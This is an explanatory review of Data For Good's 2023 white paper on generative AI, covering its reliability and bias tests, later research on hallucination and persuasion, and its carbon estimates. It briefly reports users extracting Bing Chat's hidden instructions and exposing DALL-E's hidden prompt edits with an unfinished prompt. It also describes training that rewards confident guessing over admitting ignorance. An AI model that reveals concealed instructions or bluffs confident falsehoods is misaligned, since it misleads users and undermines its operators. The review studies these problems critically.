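# "Les grands défis de l'IA générative": Data For Good's 2023 white paper on generative AI

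## The collective, the report and its reception

In July 2023 the French association Data For Good published *Les grands défis de l'IA générative* ("The great challenges of generative AI"), a white paper of just over 100 pages on AI that produces new text, images, sound or video instead of classifying existing data. Several dozen volunteers produced it, many of them with jobs in data and software. Its four chapters cover the reliability of information, authorship and personal data, algorithmic bias, and the environment. The cover lists the intended readers as users, artists, developers and *décideurs* (decision-makers), which here means both company managers and public policymakers.

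Generative AI was hard to avoid when the white paper came out in 2023. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public in November 2022, gained close to 100 million users within a few months, while Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E turned typed descriptions into pictures. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a large neural network that can write because its developers train it to predict the next piece of a text. Training builds the model, and inference is each later use of it to answer a request. Developers train a given model once, perhaps with some later updates, but inference happens every time a user asks a question, and much of the white paper's environmental argument depends on that difference.

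### Data For Good in 2023

Data For Good is a French non-profit (*association loi 1901*) that says it was founded in 2014. Its members are data scientists, engineers, developers and designers who volunteer for charities, NGOs and social enterprises. Each year the association runs "acceleration seasons" in which volunteers help about ten projects, and by 2023 it counted more than 100 projects since its creation. The foreword to the white paper mentions work against illegal fishing and campaigns to raise awareness of biodiversity loss and sexism in cinema.

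The membership figure of more than 4,000 volunteers also comes from the association itself. It appears in nearly the same wording on the *Data for Good* page of data.gouv.fr, the French government's open-data portal, and in Data For Good's profile on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so these repetitions are not independent evidence. The figure also does not show how many volunteers were active in any given year.

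The best-supported founding date for Data For Good is 2014, which the association gives in the white paper and on the government portal. The copyright line on its *Faire un don* page ("Make a donation") starts in 2015. Green IO, a podcast on digital sustainability, presented Lou Welgryn and Théo Alves Da Costa in 2023 as the association's two founders, but a founding by the pair around 2018 would not fit the earlier date. In the white paper they sign as people in charge of the association, not as founders, and the credits list Alves Da Costa as co-president. Most likely the podcast used "founders" loosely for the people then running the association.

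The *Serment d'Hippocrate du Data Scientist* ("Hippocratic oath for data scientists"), a charter of professional ethics, dates from 2018. By the association's count, thousands of AI professionals have signed it. The white paper refers data scientists to it for broader advice than its own recommendations on generative models. By 2023, though, the association's leaders no longer thought an oath was enough. They wrote in the foreword that they were watching, powerless, as generative AI threatened to spread disinformation, manipulate elections and violate privacy, and that "we must go further".

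### A volunteer's objection

The project began with a small internal dispute, according to the foreword by Welgryn, Alves Da Costa and Benjamin Rouif. The association needed images to publicise an event and planned to make them with Midjourney to supplement its graphic designer's work, but a volunteer questioned the plan and raised the issue of copyright. Around the same time, the association noticed how much generative AI had sped up its own public-interest projects, which rely on volunteers' time and are always short of it. The people who set out to examine the technology were therefore already using it and had something to gain from it, as they openly acknowledge.

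Volunteers researched and wrote the white paper between January and June 2023, and its material reflects this period. The first chapter, for example, uses a Google Trends chart of 10 March 2023 and a February 2023 survey by the polling firm Morning Consult on how far people trust generative AI.

The credits list 39 authors and contributors. Robin Lespagnol, a data project manager, coordinated the report unpaid. Many of the contributors are data scientists and analysts, but the list also includes the lawyers Imane Bello and Claire Poirson, an auditor of banks' risk models, and a student at the engineering school CentraleSupélec. No one is listed as an artist or a labour economist, which may partly explain what the report leaves out. The two external reviewers, David Ekchajzer and Laurent Eskenazi, both came from Boavizta, a French group that works on measuring the environmental footprint of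 digital technology, so the environmental chapter had readers who knew its subject well. The credits list no outside specialist in copyright, data protection or bias.

Clément Mayer of the consultancy Ekimetrics is among the contributors, and chapter 4 draws on an Ekimetrics survey of 314 company leaders about what holds them back from using generative AI. The leaders wanted to know more about how it works and to have guarantees on personal data and economic returns. The survey plays a minor part in the argument, and the credits show Mayer's affiliation.

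### "Techno-lucidity"

The foreword opens with a quotation from the astrophysicist Aurélien Barrau, who objects to using the word "intelligence" for algorithms and holds that the only meaningful question is about ends, or where we want to go. Welgryn, Alves Da Costa and Rouif take this up and describe a public debate stuck between two stories, Silicon Valley's promise of a golden age and the *Terminator* story of machines that take control. Between them is a silent majority that lives with the technology and hardly questions it.

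Data For Good's answer is to become *techno-lucide*, or "techno-lucid", that is, to be clear about the place one wants technology to have and to ask why before asking how. In practice, this means dropping superfluous uses and deciding collectively which of the others deserve limited resources. The collective asks how generative AI affects our lives and under what conditions it can be useful to us. Its guiding principle in answering is well-being and the preservation of living things.

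This starting point has values built in, and the foreword's three authors write that technology is never neutral. It also makes the second half of the question harder than it looks. Volunteers can measure, or at least estimate, a model's electricity use, but they can't measure which uses are superfluous. The foreword leaves that to collective choice and offers no test for telling a superfluous use from a reasonable need.

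### What the four chapters cover

Chapter 1 is about reliability. A model can write on any subject, but there is no guarantee that the text is right, either because the model hallucinates, producing plausible but false outputs, or because someone uses it to deceive, as with deepfakes. Chapter 2 covers who owns what a model produces (the owner of the training data, the model's creator, the provider or the user) and what the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, already requires of chatbot makers. Chapter 3 describes cases of algorithmic bias, in which a system disadvantages part of the population because it reproduces existing discrimination or because that group is scarce in its training data. It has sections on ethnicity, gender, age and politics, the last of which includes the American outlook of the leading models. In chapter 4, the longest at 28 pages, the volunteers add up the electricity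 and hardware behind generative AI, estimate that the use of ChatGPT in January 2023 alone emitted more than 10,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases, and conclude that the best remedy is to use such tools less.

"Les grands défis de l'IA générative" puts its recommendations for users, data scientists and decision-makers right after the executive summary and before the evidence, so a busy reader could read only the advice.

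### What has no chapter

Welgryn, Alves Da Costa and Rouif write that the report does not aim to be exhaustive. Their foreword lists education, productivity, employment and cybersecurity among the areas that generative AI affects, but none of the four has a chapter. The executive summary mentions employment as one of the public's worries, and chapter 3 has a short part on age bias at work. No heading in the report is about which jobs the technology might change or remove, although this was already among the first things people asked about ChatGPT.

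The workers who label training data and screen out toxic text have no heading either. The volunteers explain in the executive summary that OpenAI took in as much of the web as it could and then brought in "human safeguards" to limit toxic output, but they don't say there who these people were or what they earned. The gap is odd because these workers are part of the supply chain, and the volunteers consider other parts of it. Chapter 4 covers the whole life cycle of digital hardware, and the volunteers ask data scientists to count rare earths among a model's indirect impacts.

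The white paper discusses corporate power mostly in scattered remarks. Chapter 3 has a section on the consequences of a "West Coast Effect". In the recommendations, the volunteers suggest checking that the governing bodies of AI companies are themselves "aligned", given that the machine-learning world is often mostly white and male. In chapter 4, they declare that prioritizing digital sobriety (*sobriété numérique*, limiting digital services to uses worth their environmental cost) cannot fit within a responsible capitalism, but soon afterwards they call for training executives, with e-learning modules at the railway group SNCF as the example.

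Data For Good also recommends that decision-makers limit the proliferation of AI products and companies, since each new one adds to the environmental impact. Having fewer developers would reduce duplicated training, but it would also give more power to those that remain, unless their models were open for everyone to reuse. The volunteers do favour open-source models and "shared solutions", but here they argue for openness as a way to avoid wasting resources and do not discuss who would control the few remaining models.

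### Reception

The white paper seems to have received little press coverage. Newspaper and magazine articles about it are hard to find, whether from July 2023 or the year after, though one may well exist behind a paywall or in a trade publication. Without a body of reviews, it is hard to tell what journalists took from the report or criticized in it.

The University of Strasbourg hosts a copy of "Les grands défis de l'IA générative" on its website, though this doesn't show how many people read it. Welgryn and Alves Da Costa, who co-wrote the foreword, discussed the environmental impact of AI on the Green IO podcast with Anastasis Stamatis, the founder of a company called Dataphoria. The episode's blurb includes the line "It’s not that much about the training", which is also the main point of chapter 4. Welgryn also appeared as the association's president on Planet is the Limit, a French podcast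 on planetary boundaries. In these appearances they were presenting their own ideas, so the episodes are not independent judgments of the paper.

Two official reports from the following eighteen months cover related subjects. In February 2024, the deputies Pradal and Rambaud (2024) presented *Rapport d’information sur les défis de l’intelligence artificielle générative* to the National Assembly's law committee. It covers personal data and the use of generated content, which is close to the subject of the white paper's chapter 2, and its title resembles the white paper's. In January 2025, France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), which advises the government and parliament, issued an opinion on AI, *Pour une intelligence artificielle au service de l’intérêt général*, by the rapporteurs Meyer and Tordeux Bitker (2025). Its title includes the phrase "in the service of the general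 interest", which Data For Good uses for its own mission.

These resemblances are no reason to credit the white paper with an effect on French policy. "L'intérêt général" is a stock phrase of French public life, and people who write about generative AI and personal data within a few months of each other will cover many of the same topics whether or not they have read each other.

### The collective in 2026

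Data For Good still runs volunteer projects, as it did before the white paper. It launched its fifteenth season at an online event on 7 November 2026, and its invitation to the event asked newcomers to join a project for four months (Data For Good, 2026). The association also still uses vocabulary from 2023. On the sign-up page for its newsletter, *Techno-lucide*, it promises to keep explaining the effects of a "forced march" rollout of AI in daily life.

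Data For Good described itself as entirely volunteer-run in 2023 and now has salaried staff. On its donation page, it seeks funds for "une tech moins présente", a less present technology that takes care of people, nature and living things. It argues there that more technology does not always mean more progress, and that using technology better includes knowing when to use less of it. Donors who give 60 euros a month receive a signed copy of *IA, le grand enfumage* (roughly, "AI, the great smokescreen"), a book by Welgryn and Alves Da Costa.

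The call for less partly continues the volunteers' position in 2023, when they already wanted to remove superfluous uses. But they added then that digital sobriety meant understanding generative AI well enough to use it better, not giving it up, and the tone has hardened since. The larger change concerns power, which had no chapter in 2023 and is now one of the association's three stated lines of work. The association opposes the concentration of power in the hands of tech giants, lobbies elected officials for legislation, and wants to support local groups that fight the building of harmful infrastructure. It is also moving its own tools away from the big American platforms, as far as it can.

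This position becomes a concrete demand in the case of data centres. GreenVoice's petition *DATA CENTERS PARTOUT, DÉMOCRATIE NULLE PART* ("Data centres everywhere, democracy nowhere"), which carries Data For Good's logo, calls for a democratic debate on AI and a moratorium on very large data centres in France. It is addressed to Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu and the ministers for AI and for the ecological transition. In September 2026, according to La Lettre's *La fronde anti-data centers s'organise en France* (2026), French associations and local groups opposed to data centres were trying to coordinate nationally after the industry lobby France Datacenter had outpaced them, with a project by the Japanese company SoftBank as their symbolic target. In early November, Euronews' *En Europe, plus de 100 organisations réclament un moratoire* (2026) reported a Europe-wide demand for a halt to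 large centres. A few days later, Hiver (2026), in *On n’en veut pas*, described the French groups' local protests as starting to join up.

The moratorium is in slight tension with advice from 2023. In chapter 4, the volunteers greet France's low-carbon electricity with a "Cocorico", the French cock-crow of national pride, and recommend hosting AI applications there instead of in Amazon's or Microsoft's default data centre. The two positions can be reconciled, since choosing where to run computing that will happen anyway is different from building capacity for more of it. In the same passage, Data For Good also warned that if everyone moved their computing to find cleaner electricity, the shift could itself lead to more data centres and servers.

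## Tests of models for reliability and bias

Most of the first-hand evidence in chapters 1 and 3 of the white paper comes from prompts that volunteers entered into ChatGPT, DALL-E and Midjourney in the first months of 2023. The paper usually presents a single screenshot of the output, though one test counted results across almost 2,000 images. The models are long out of date, but it still matters how well the tests were designed and whether later researchers found the same faults in newer models.

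### Truth, trust and reliability

Chapter 1 distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Truth (*véracité*) is a property of statements, which are either true or false; "1 + 1 = 3" is false. Data For Good applies the term only to statements whose meaning people broadly agree on. This excludes "Roger Federer is the most influential athlete of all time", because there is no agreed way to measure influence. Trust (*confiance*) applies to the *rapporteur*, or reporter, who passes the information on, such as a teacher, a newspaper or ChatGPT. Trusting a reporter means presuming that it will not deceive on purpose. Reliability (*fiabilité*) is a subjective estimate of how likely a statement is to be true. Data For Good uses the example of grandparents to show that a sincere reporter can still be unreliable, since they can be honest but bad at mental arithmetic.

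Data For Good's volunteers think a chatbot's model has no intention of lying unless the organisation that distributes it has bad intentions, but a user can infer little from this about whether a given answer is right. To judge that, the volunteers consider how the user phrases the request, what objective the developers trained the model for, and what information the model has.

The wording of a request and everything earlier in the conversation affect the quality of the answer. Part of that context may be hidden from the user. In February 2023, for example, users extracted built-in instructions and the code name "Sydney" from Microsoft's Bing Chat.

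On 12 March 2023, the Data For Good volunteers asked ChatGPT when its knowledge ended. It gave September 2021 as the end of its training data, but then confidently described the events of February 2022 and said it lacked information only from March 2022 onward. Data For Good suggests, among other explanations, that the date came from hidden instructions OpenAI had not updated, or that the model was presenting extrapolated trends as events. Its answers about Covid-19 for February and March were similar, which slightly favours extrapolation, but one conversation can't settle the question. A better test would use an event nobody could extrapolate, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The volunteers still draw sound advice from the test, which is to ask a model about a period it cannot know and to be careful if it answers without reservation.

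### Why a model guesses

According to the white paper, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to give answers that seem satisfactory rather than answers with correct reasoning. This results from the training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After a model has learned to predict text, people write sample requests and good answers to them, then rank several of the model's own answers to the same request. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings and use its scores as a reward when they adjust the first. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, OpenAI hired some of these people through the freelance platform Upwork.

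This loop checks facts only through the raters' judgment. If a rater cannot tell a real date from an invented one, both earn the same reward, and the invented date may well earn more than "I don't know". Later work supports the volunteers here. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that they prefer answers that agree with them.

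Human ratings are only part of the explanation, though. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination back to the earlier stage, when the model learns to predict text. Their argument turns any text generator into a classifier: if the model gives a sentence a probability above a certain threshold, count that as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as "error". They then test this classifier on a half-and-half mix of valid sentences and random errors, and prove that, roughly,

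rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification.

A model will therefore produce falsehoods wherever it can't tell true from false. Birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern links a name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has just finished this stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, which is always more than "I don't know" scores. If a wrong answer lost a point, the average would be *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, and guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues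 want the scoring of the main benchmarks changed, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh benchmarks that reward guessing.

The mathematical result holds even for training data without errors, which weakens one piece of the white paper's advice. The volunteers ask data scientists to check that their training sources are truthful to avoid some falsehoods, and this probably does avoid some of them.

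Hallucination has become rarer but still occurs. According to Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a 4.2% rate on factual questions for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The accuracy threshold is necessary because a model could avoid hallucinating by declining every question. Voss also reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. This increase doesn't contradict the low hallucination rate, since much of it could come from more lawyers using AI.

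### Reasoning

The discussion of reasoning is the most outdated part of Chapter 1. The volunteers wrote that generative AI did less well at tasks that require reasoning, and reprinted a December 2022 tweet showing ChatGPT failing to work out whether Abraham Lincoln and his assassin were on the same continent at the time of the murder. But they added that these abilities had already clearly improved by mid-2023.

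KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) recounts that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, made with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The maintainers of Lean's mathematical library and tools certified it a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the proved theorem exactly matched the library's existing statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs checked the proof.

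The white paper uses mathematics as its example of a field where everyone agrees what a statement means. In mathematics, readers can also establish whether a statement is true without trusting whoever reports it. No human can read 17 million lines, so a program checks them and nobody has to take Claude's word for them, but most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way.

### The DALL-E portraits

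Caroline Jean-Pierre ran the most systematic test in the white paper at the end of March 2023. Using DALL-E's API, she requested portraits of a "person", a "senior person" and a "retired person", each combined with 22 adjectives drawn from pairs of opposites. DALL-E made 30 images for each combination, or 660 per category and 1,980 in all. The white paper gives only percentages, but the counts can be calculated from them.

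| Category | Men | Women | Undetermined | Women who looked European |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 87.9% (580) | 7.3% (48) | 4.8% (32) | 60.4% (29 of 48) |
| Senior person | 88.6% (585) | 9.2% (61) | 2.1% (14) | 100% (61 of 61) |
| Retired person | 97.7% (645) | 1.5% (10) | 0.8% (5) | 100% (10 of 10) |

The result on gender is hard to dispute, because DALL-E drew only ten retired women in 660 attempts even though women outnumber men among older people in most countries.

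The result on ancestry is much weaker. Data For Good states that 100% of the senior and retired women were of Caucasian origin, but the figure for retired women is based on ten pictures. Even if a quarter of the retired women DALL-E generates looked non-European, a batch of ten would contain none of them about one time in eighteen. The evidence is better for the 61 senior women, where the same calculation puts the likely maximum non-European share near 5%.

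Both calculations wrongly treat the images as independent. All of the people who looked Asian in the "senior person" category, about 29 of them, came from just two adjectives, "troublesome" and "relaxed". Images made from one prompt evidently resemble each other, so the 660 images carry less information than 660 independent ones would. Someone also judged the ancestry of the synthetic faces from their appearance, and the white paper gives no rules for the sorting and no sign that a second person repeated it.

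The use of the API also matters because OpenAI had been adding words such as "black" or "female" to requests typed into DALL-E's public interface, but apparently not to those sent through the API. Users discovered this in 2022 when they asked for a person wearing a shirt "that says", left the sentence unfinished, and saw the added words on the shirts. Jean-Pierre's figures therefore describe the underlying model better than they describe what the public saw, which is consistent with the volunteers' claim that OpenAI had covered up the bias without removing it.

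It is less clear whether newer image models have the same fault. An unsigned French teaching document, *Biais IA Document Enseignant Approfondissement*, says that the output looks balanced when the user asks for one person, but that a gendered hierarchy returns in pictures of groups. One would expect this pattern if developers had mainly corrected the output for the prompts that testers like to try, but an unsigned handout is weak evidence for it.

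### Pronouns and jobs

For text, the volunteers' main evidence is a table they reprint from Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues. It compares the share of women in ten occupations with the probability that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, used "she" or "he". The probability of "he" was 0.98 for software engineers, 78% of whom are men, and the probability of "she" was 0.99 for nannies, 95% of whom are women.

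This kind of exaggeration needs no special explanation, because a model that always chose the most common pronoun for each job would turn every gender majority into 100%. Paediatricians are an exception, because 72% are women but GPT-4 gave "he" a probability of 0.83. The volunteers attribute this to medical sexism so ingrained that the texts reverse the real proportions. They may be right, but GPT-4 did not treat every medical specialty as male, since it gave "she" a probability of 0.93 for obstetrician-gynaecologists, 85% of whom are women.

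The white paper misquotes its own table. The text gives orthopaedic surgeons as 97% men and 3% women, while the table beside it has 93% and 7%. The wrong figures match the row for plumbers. The error does not affect the argument.

Larger tests found the same tendency before and after. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model was more likely to follow 83% of 388 occupations with a male word than a female one. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) tested four models of that year on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. The models were on average 6.8 times more likely to pick a stereotypically female job when the pronoun was female, and their answers mentioned the ambiguity only 5% of the time.

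By 2024, models did not always amplify gender stereotypes. According to *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024), about 80% of American software engineers are men, but only 1% of the software engineers in stories by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were. For chief executives, the figures were 69% and 6%. Butchers, farmers and construction workers in the stories were still 95% to 100% male, and nurses were almost all female. Developers seem to have overcorrected the stereotype in the prestigious jobs that critics check and left the other jobs alone. Other models still followed the stereotypes. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Command R+ most often assigned men the job of financial analyst and women the job of social worker.

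*GRUFF* (2026) studies German, which makes it more relevant to French readers than studies of English. German articles and nouns mark gender, as French ones do, so the sentence shows which pronoun is correct. Models still sometimes ignore this and use the pronoun traditionally associated with the job. This is a grammatical error, whereas in English a model may only be guessing.

### How bias enters, and how a good score hides it

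Data For Good traces bias first to the training data. Developers have to choose what to include, and for GPT-3 they chose about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly in English and mostly from the internet, which leaves out people who are not online. Even a perfectly representative selection would carry over the prejudices of the society that wrote it. Removing sensitive variables such as gender or origin doesn't solve this, because other variables can reveal them. A postcode, for example, can reveal a good deal about ethnic origin. Data For Good warns that, for the same reason, testing an algorithm with two CVs that differ only in gender often fails to detect discrimination.

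Evaluation can then hide the damage. A common measure is the F-score, which combines precision (the share of the model's selections that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the model finds). The white paper mistakenly defines recall as the share the model *missed*, but the error does not affect its main point. Suppose a model screens 1,000 job applicants, 900 from a majority and 100 from a minority, and half of each group is qualified.

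| Invented example | Qualified | Rightly selected | Wrongly selected | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 450 | 430 | 20 | 0.96 |
| Minority | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Everyone | 500 | 440 | 30 | 0.91 |

An employer who looked only at the bottom row would think the model was excellent, even though it overlooks four out of five qualified applicants from the minority. Computing the score separately for each group avoids this mistake, but testers need to know which group each applicant belongs to. The volunteers point out that testers often lack this information.

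### Heroines, voters and a telescope

The remaining tests are single prompts. When the volunteers asked ChatGPT for great figures of the French Resistance, it listed only men. They then asked for ten heroines, and the list included Yvette Roudy, a politician who was about ten years old at the time, and two women who never existed. The volunteers classify this as gender bias, but it is also a hallucination, and the two are probably connected. If Kalai and colleagues are right that models invent most where facts are rare in the training data, they will invent more when asked about people whom historians have neglected.

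In another test, ChatGPT said that democracies should not punish people who do not vote, because democracies educate citizens and do not punish them. As a statement of fact, this explanation is wrong, since Belgium and Australia both have compulsory voting with penalties. Data For Good takes the answer as a sign of political positioning, alongside tests from 2022 that placed ChatGPT on the progressive, liberal centre-left. But many people in all parties oppose fines for non-voters, so the answer is weak evidence that ChatGPT leans left or right.

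The white paper's claim of American bias relies on an error by Google's Bard. At its launch in February 2023, Bard credited the American-led James Webb telescope with the first images of a planet outside the solar system, although the European VLT in Chile had taken them in 2004. The volunteers attribute the error to an American view of the world, which Google's own reviewers had failed to question. It could equally be an ordinary hallucination that happened to favour an American instrument. Telling the two apart would require collecting many such errors and counting how often they favour each country. The predominance of English in the training data is better evidence of cultural bias than this single error.

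A single prompt is also a weak test because the same question can get a different answer the next time. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the AI benchmark run by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, is named for this problem. Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam to measure how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). The bias audits that the white paper recommends would need to repeat their prompts too, because a single screenshot shows that a model can fail but not how often it does.

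### Persuasion and manipulation

The volunteers feared that generative AI would help people manipulate elections. They cited ChatGPT's ability to write a speech on peace in Europe in the vocabulary of the left or the right. They thought the speech hollow but passable, though the example did not show that it could persuade anyone. Researchers have since tested persuasion directly, and the results are more alarming in the laboratory than outside it.

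*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with crowd workers, professional canvassers and champion debaters in 18,978 text conversations. The models moved opinions on British policy by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did and were more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. Their advantage came from the quantity of text they produced. A model's reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with coached debaters.

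The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the other side had made things up. These measurements support the white paper's concern about answers that merely seem satisfactory. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, which casts doubt on the labels that the volunteers recommend.

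Whether a model raises or lowers belief in a conspiracy theory depends on who gives it instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could do both, and that telling a model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote a conspiracy theory. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that was asked to supply relevant facts and counterarguments, but not asked to persuade, still cut conspiracy belief by almost 12 points.

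These effects fade, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Few people, moreover, would spend a quarter of an hour letting a chatbot try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a situation closer to daily life and to the white paper's concern about a chatbot with a political slant. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after one openly persuasive conversation.

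Elections seem to resemble the eight weeks more than the single conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence that the effects measured in studies have appeared outside them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) suggests this is because most people will keep reading little political news, whether a person or an AI writes it.

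## The carbon calculation for ChatGPT

Chapter 4 of the white paper estimates ChatGPT's emissions with arithmetic that a reader can redo. Data For Good's volunteers combined energy figures from studies of two language models with an outside analyst's guesses about ChatGPT's users, and arrived at more than 10,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases for January 2023. They present this as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The calculation contains several errors, nearly all harmless. A bigger problem is that the figure for energy per request comes from a lightly used test machine.

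### Training GPT-3 and BLOOM

Data For Good compares the training of GPT-3, the OpenAI model it assumes ChatGPT runs on, with that of BLOOM, an open model that more than a thousand researchers developed using a French public supercomputer. Both models have about 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Data For Good puts GPT-3's training at 1,287 MWh of electricity and 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent (CO2eq, the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as all the greenhouse gases emitted). For BLOOM, it gives 433 MWh and 30 tonnes.

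The GPT-3 figures come from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021). Training used 10,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in AI, for 14.8 days at 330 watts each. Patterson and colleagues multiplied these numbers together, then by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.10. PUE is a data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, so 1.10 means 10% extra for cooling, lighting and other overheads. They then multiplied by a carbon intensity of 429 grams of CO2eq per kilowatt-hour of electricity, which gave 552 tonnes. The carbon intensity is the American average, not a figure for the Microsoft data centre that did the work, so the real total could be well above or below 552 tonnes.

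Location explains most of the gap in emissions between the two models. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, and its carbon intensity of 57 grams is about 7.5 times lower than the American average. BLOOM's training also used less energy, nearly three times less by the volunteers' count. Together, these two factors would make GPT-3's emissions about 22 times higher than BLOOM's, but the actual difference is a factor of about 18. The mismatch arises because GPT-3's 1,287 MWh includes the data centre's overhead and BLOOM's 433 MWh does not. Applying BLOOM's PUE of 1.2 raises its total to about 520 MWh and reduces the energy gap to a factor of 2.5, which is consistent with the difference in emissions.

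*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) also counts emissions that such comparisons usually leave out, and the volunteers follow its steps. The electricity for BLOOM's GPUs produced 24.7 tonnes. Networks, cooling and idling servers added 14.6 tonnes, a measured value that replaces the rougher PUE correction and brings the total to 39.3. BLOOM's share of manufacturing the servers and GPUs, spread over a six-year life, added 11.2 tonnes, for 50.5. Trial models, tests and evaluations added another 73.32, bringing the final total to 123.82 tonnes, about four times the initial 30.

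Some of this is arguable. Luccioni and colleagues assumed that every GPU drew its maximum of 400 watts, then added idle power, for a total of 690 MWh. The 200 kilowatts they measured for the whole system would give about 564 MWh over the same period. The project also released several of the trial models, so it is a little unfair to attribute all of their emissions to BLOOM.

The volunteers then multiply GPT-3's 552 tonnes by the same factor of four and get about 2,200 tonnes, though they concede that the method does not really apply. The result is probably too high. Manufacturing made up 22% of BLOOM's 50.5 tonnes because French electricity emits so little carbon; with American electricity, manufacturing the same equipment would have made up less than 4% of the total. In the executive summary, the volunteers go further and write that manufacturing could more than double the impact of training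 GPT-3, although it raised BLOOM's by only 28%.

The flight comparisons are inconsistent. The volunteers equate 552 tonnes with about 200 return flights between Paris and New York, or 2.8 tonnes per passenger, but 2,200 tonnes with 1,600 flights, or 1.4 tonnes each. Elsewhere they compare the 3,700 kg from making a server to three such flights, or about 1.2 tonnes each. The figure of 200 flights looks like the mistake, and 400 would be closer.

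### A month of ChatGPT

OpenAI had published no energy figures for ChatGPT, so the volunteers built an estimate from other people's numbers.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 13 million users × 15 requests | 195 million |
| Computing energy per day | × 3.96 Wh | 772 MWh |
| Computing energy per month | × 30 days | about 23 GWh |
| With data-centre overhead | × PUE of 1.10 | 25.3 GWh |
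| Emissions from electricity | × 0.39 kg CO2eq per kWh | 9,867 tonnes |
| One month's share of making the hardware | 3,617 servers over 6 years | 246 tonnes |
| Total | | 10,113 tonnes |

The monthly total multiplied by twelve is 121,356 tonnes, not the 122,351 that Data For Good reports. The hardware figure almost certainly counts the GPUs twice. Data For Good adds 1,200 kg for eight GPUs to 3,700 kg for a server, but 3,700 kg is already the sum of Luccioni and colleagues' figures of 2,500 kg for a server and 150 kg for each of eight GPUs. Counting the GPUs once reduces the hardware's monthly share to 186 tonnes. The carbon intensity of the electricity matters far more. Data For Good uses a world average of 390 grams per kilowatt-hour, but its own chart gives 522 for the United States and 57 for France, which would change the monthly electricity emissions from 9,867 tonnes to about 13,200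 or 1,440, respectively.

The figures for users, requests and servers come from *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (2023), in which Patel and Ahmad estimated what ChatGPT cost to run. They present the user and request numbers as assumptions and invite readers to challenge them. They also say their result is consistent with public remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which gives some support to the cost estimate but doesn't confirm each input.

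The 3.96 Wh figure is better sourced but fits ChatGPT badly. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM on Google's cloud for about 18 days and recorded 914 kWh for 230,768 requests. The model received 558 requests an hour, or about one every six and a half seconds, and answered them one at a time. Sixteen GPUs stayed on throughout, each drawing less than half its maximum power. Even in ten-minute stretches with almost no requests, the machine used about 0.28 kWh. About 75% of the energy went to keeping BLOOM loaded in memory, so answering a request took only about 1 Wh.

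The fixed part is shared among all requests, so the amount per request falls as traffic rises. A busy service can also process many requests together, in batches. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a study of newer GPUs, reports that batching made a system 3.2 times more energy-efficient as traffic rose from 1 to 16 requests a second. By the volunteers' numbers, ChatGPT received more than 2,000 requests a second across its servers.

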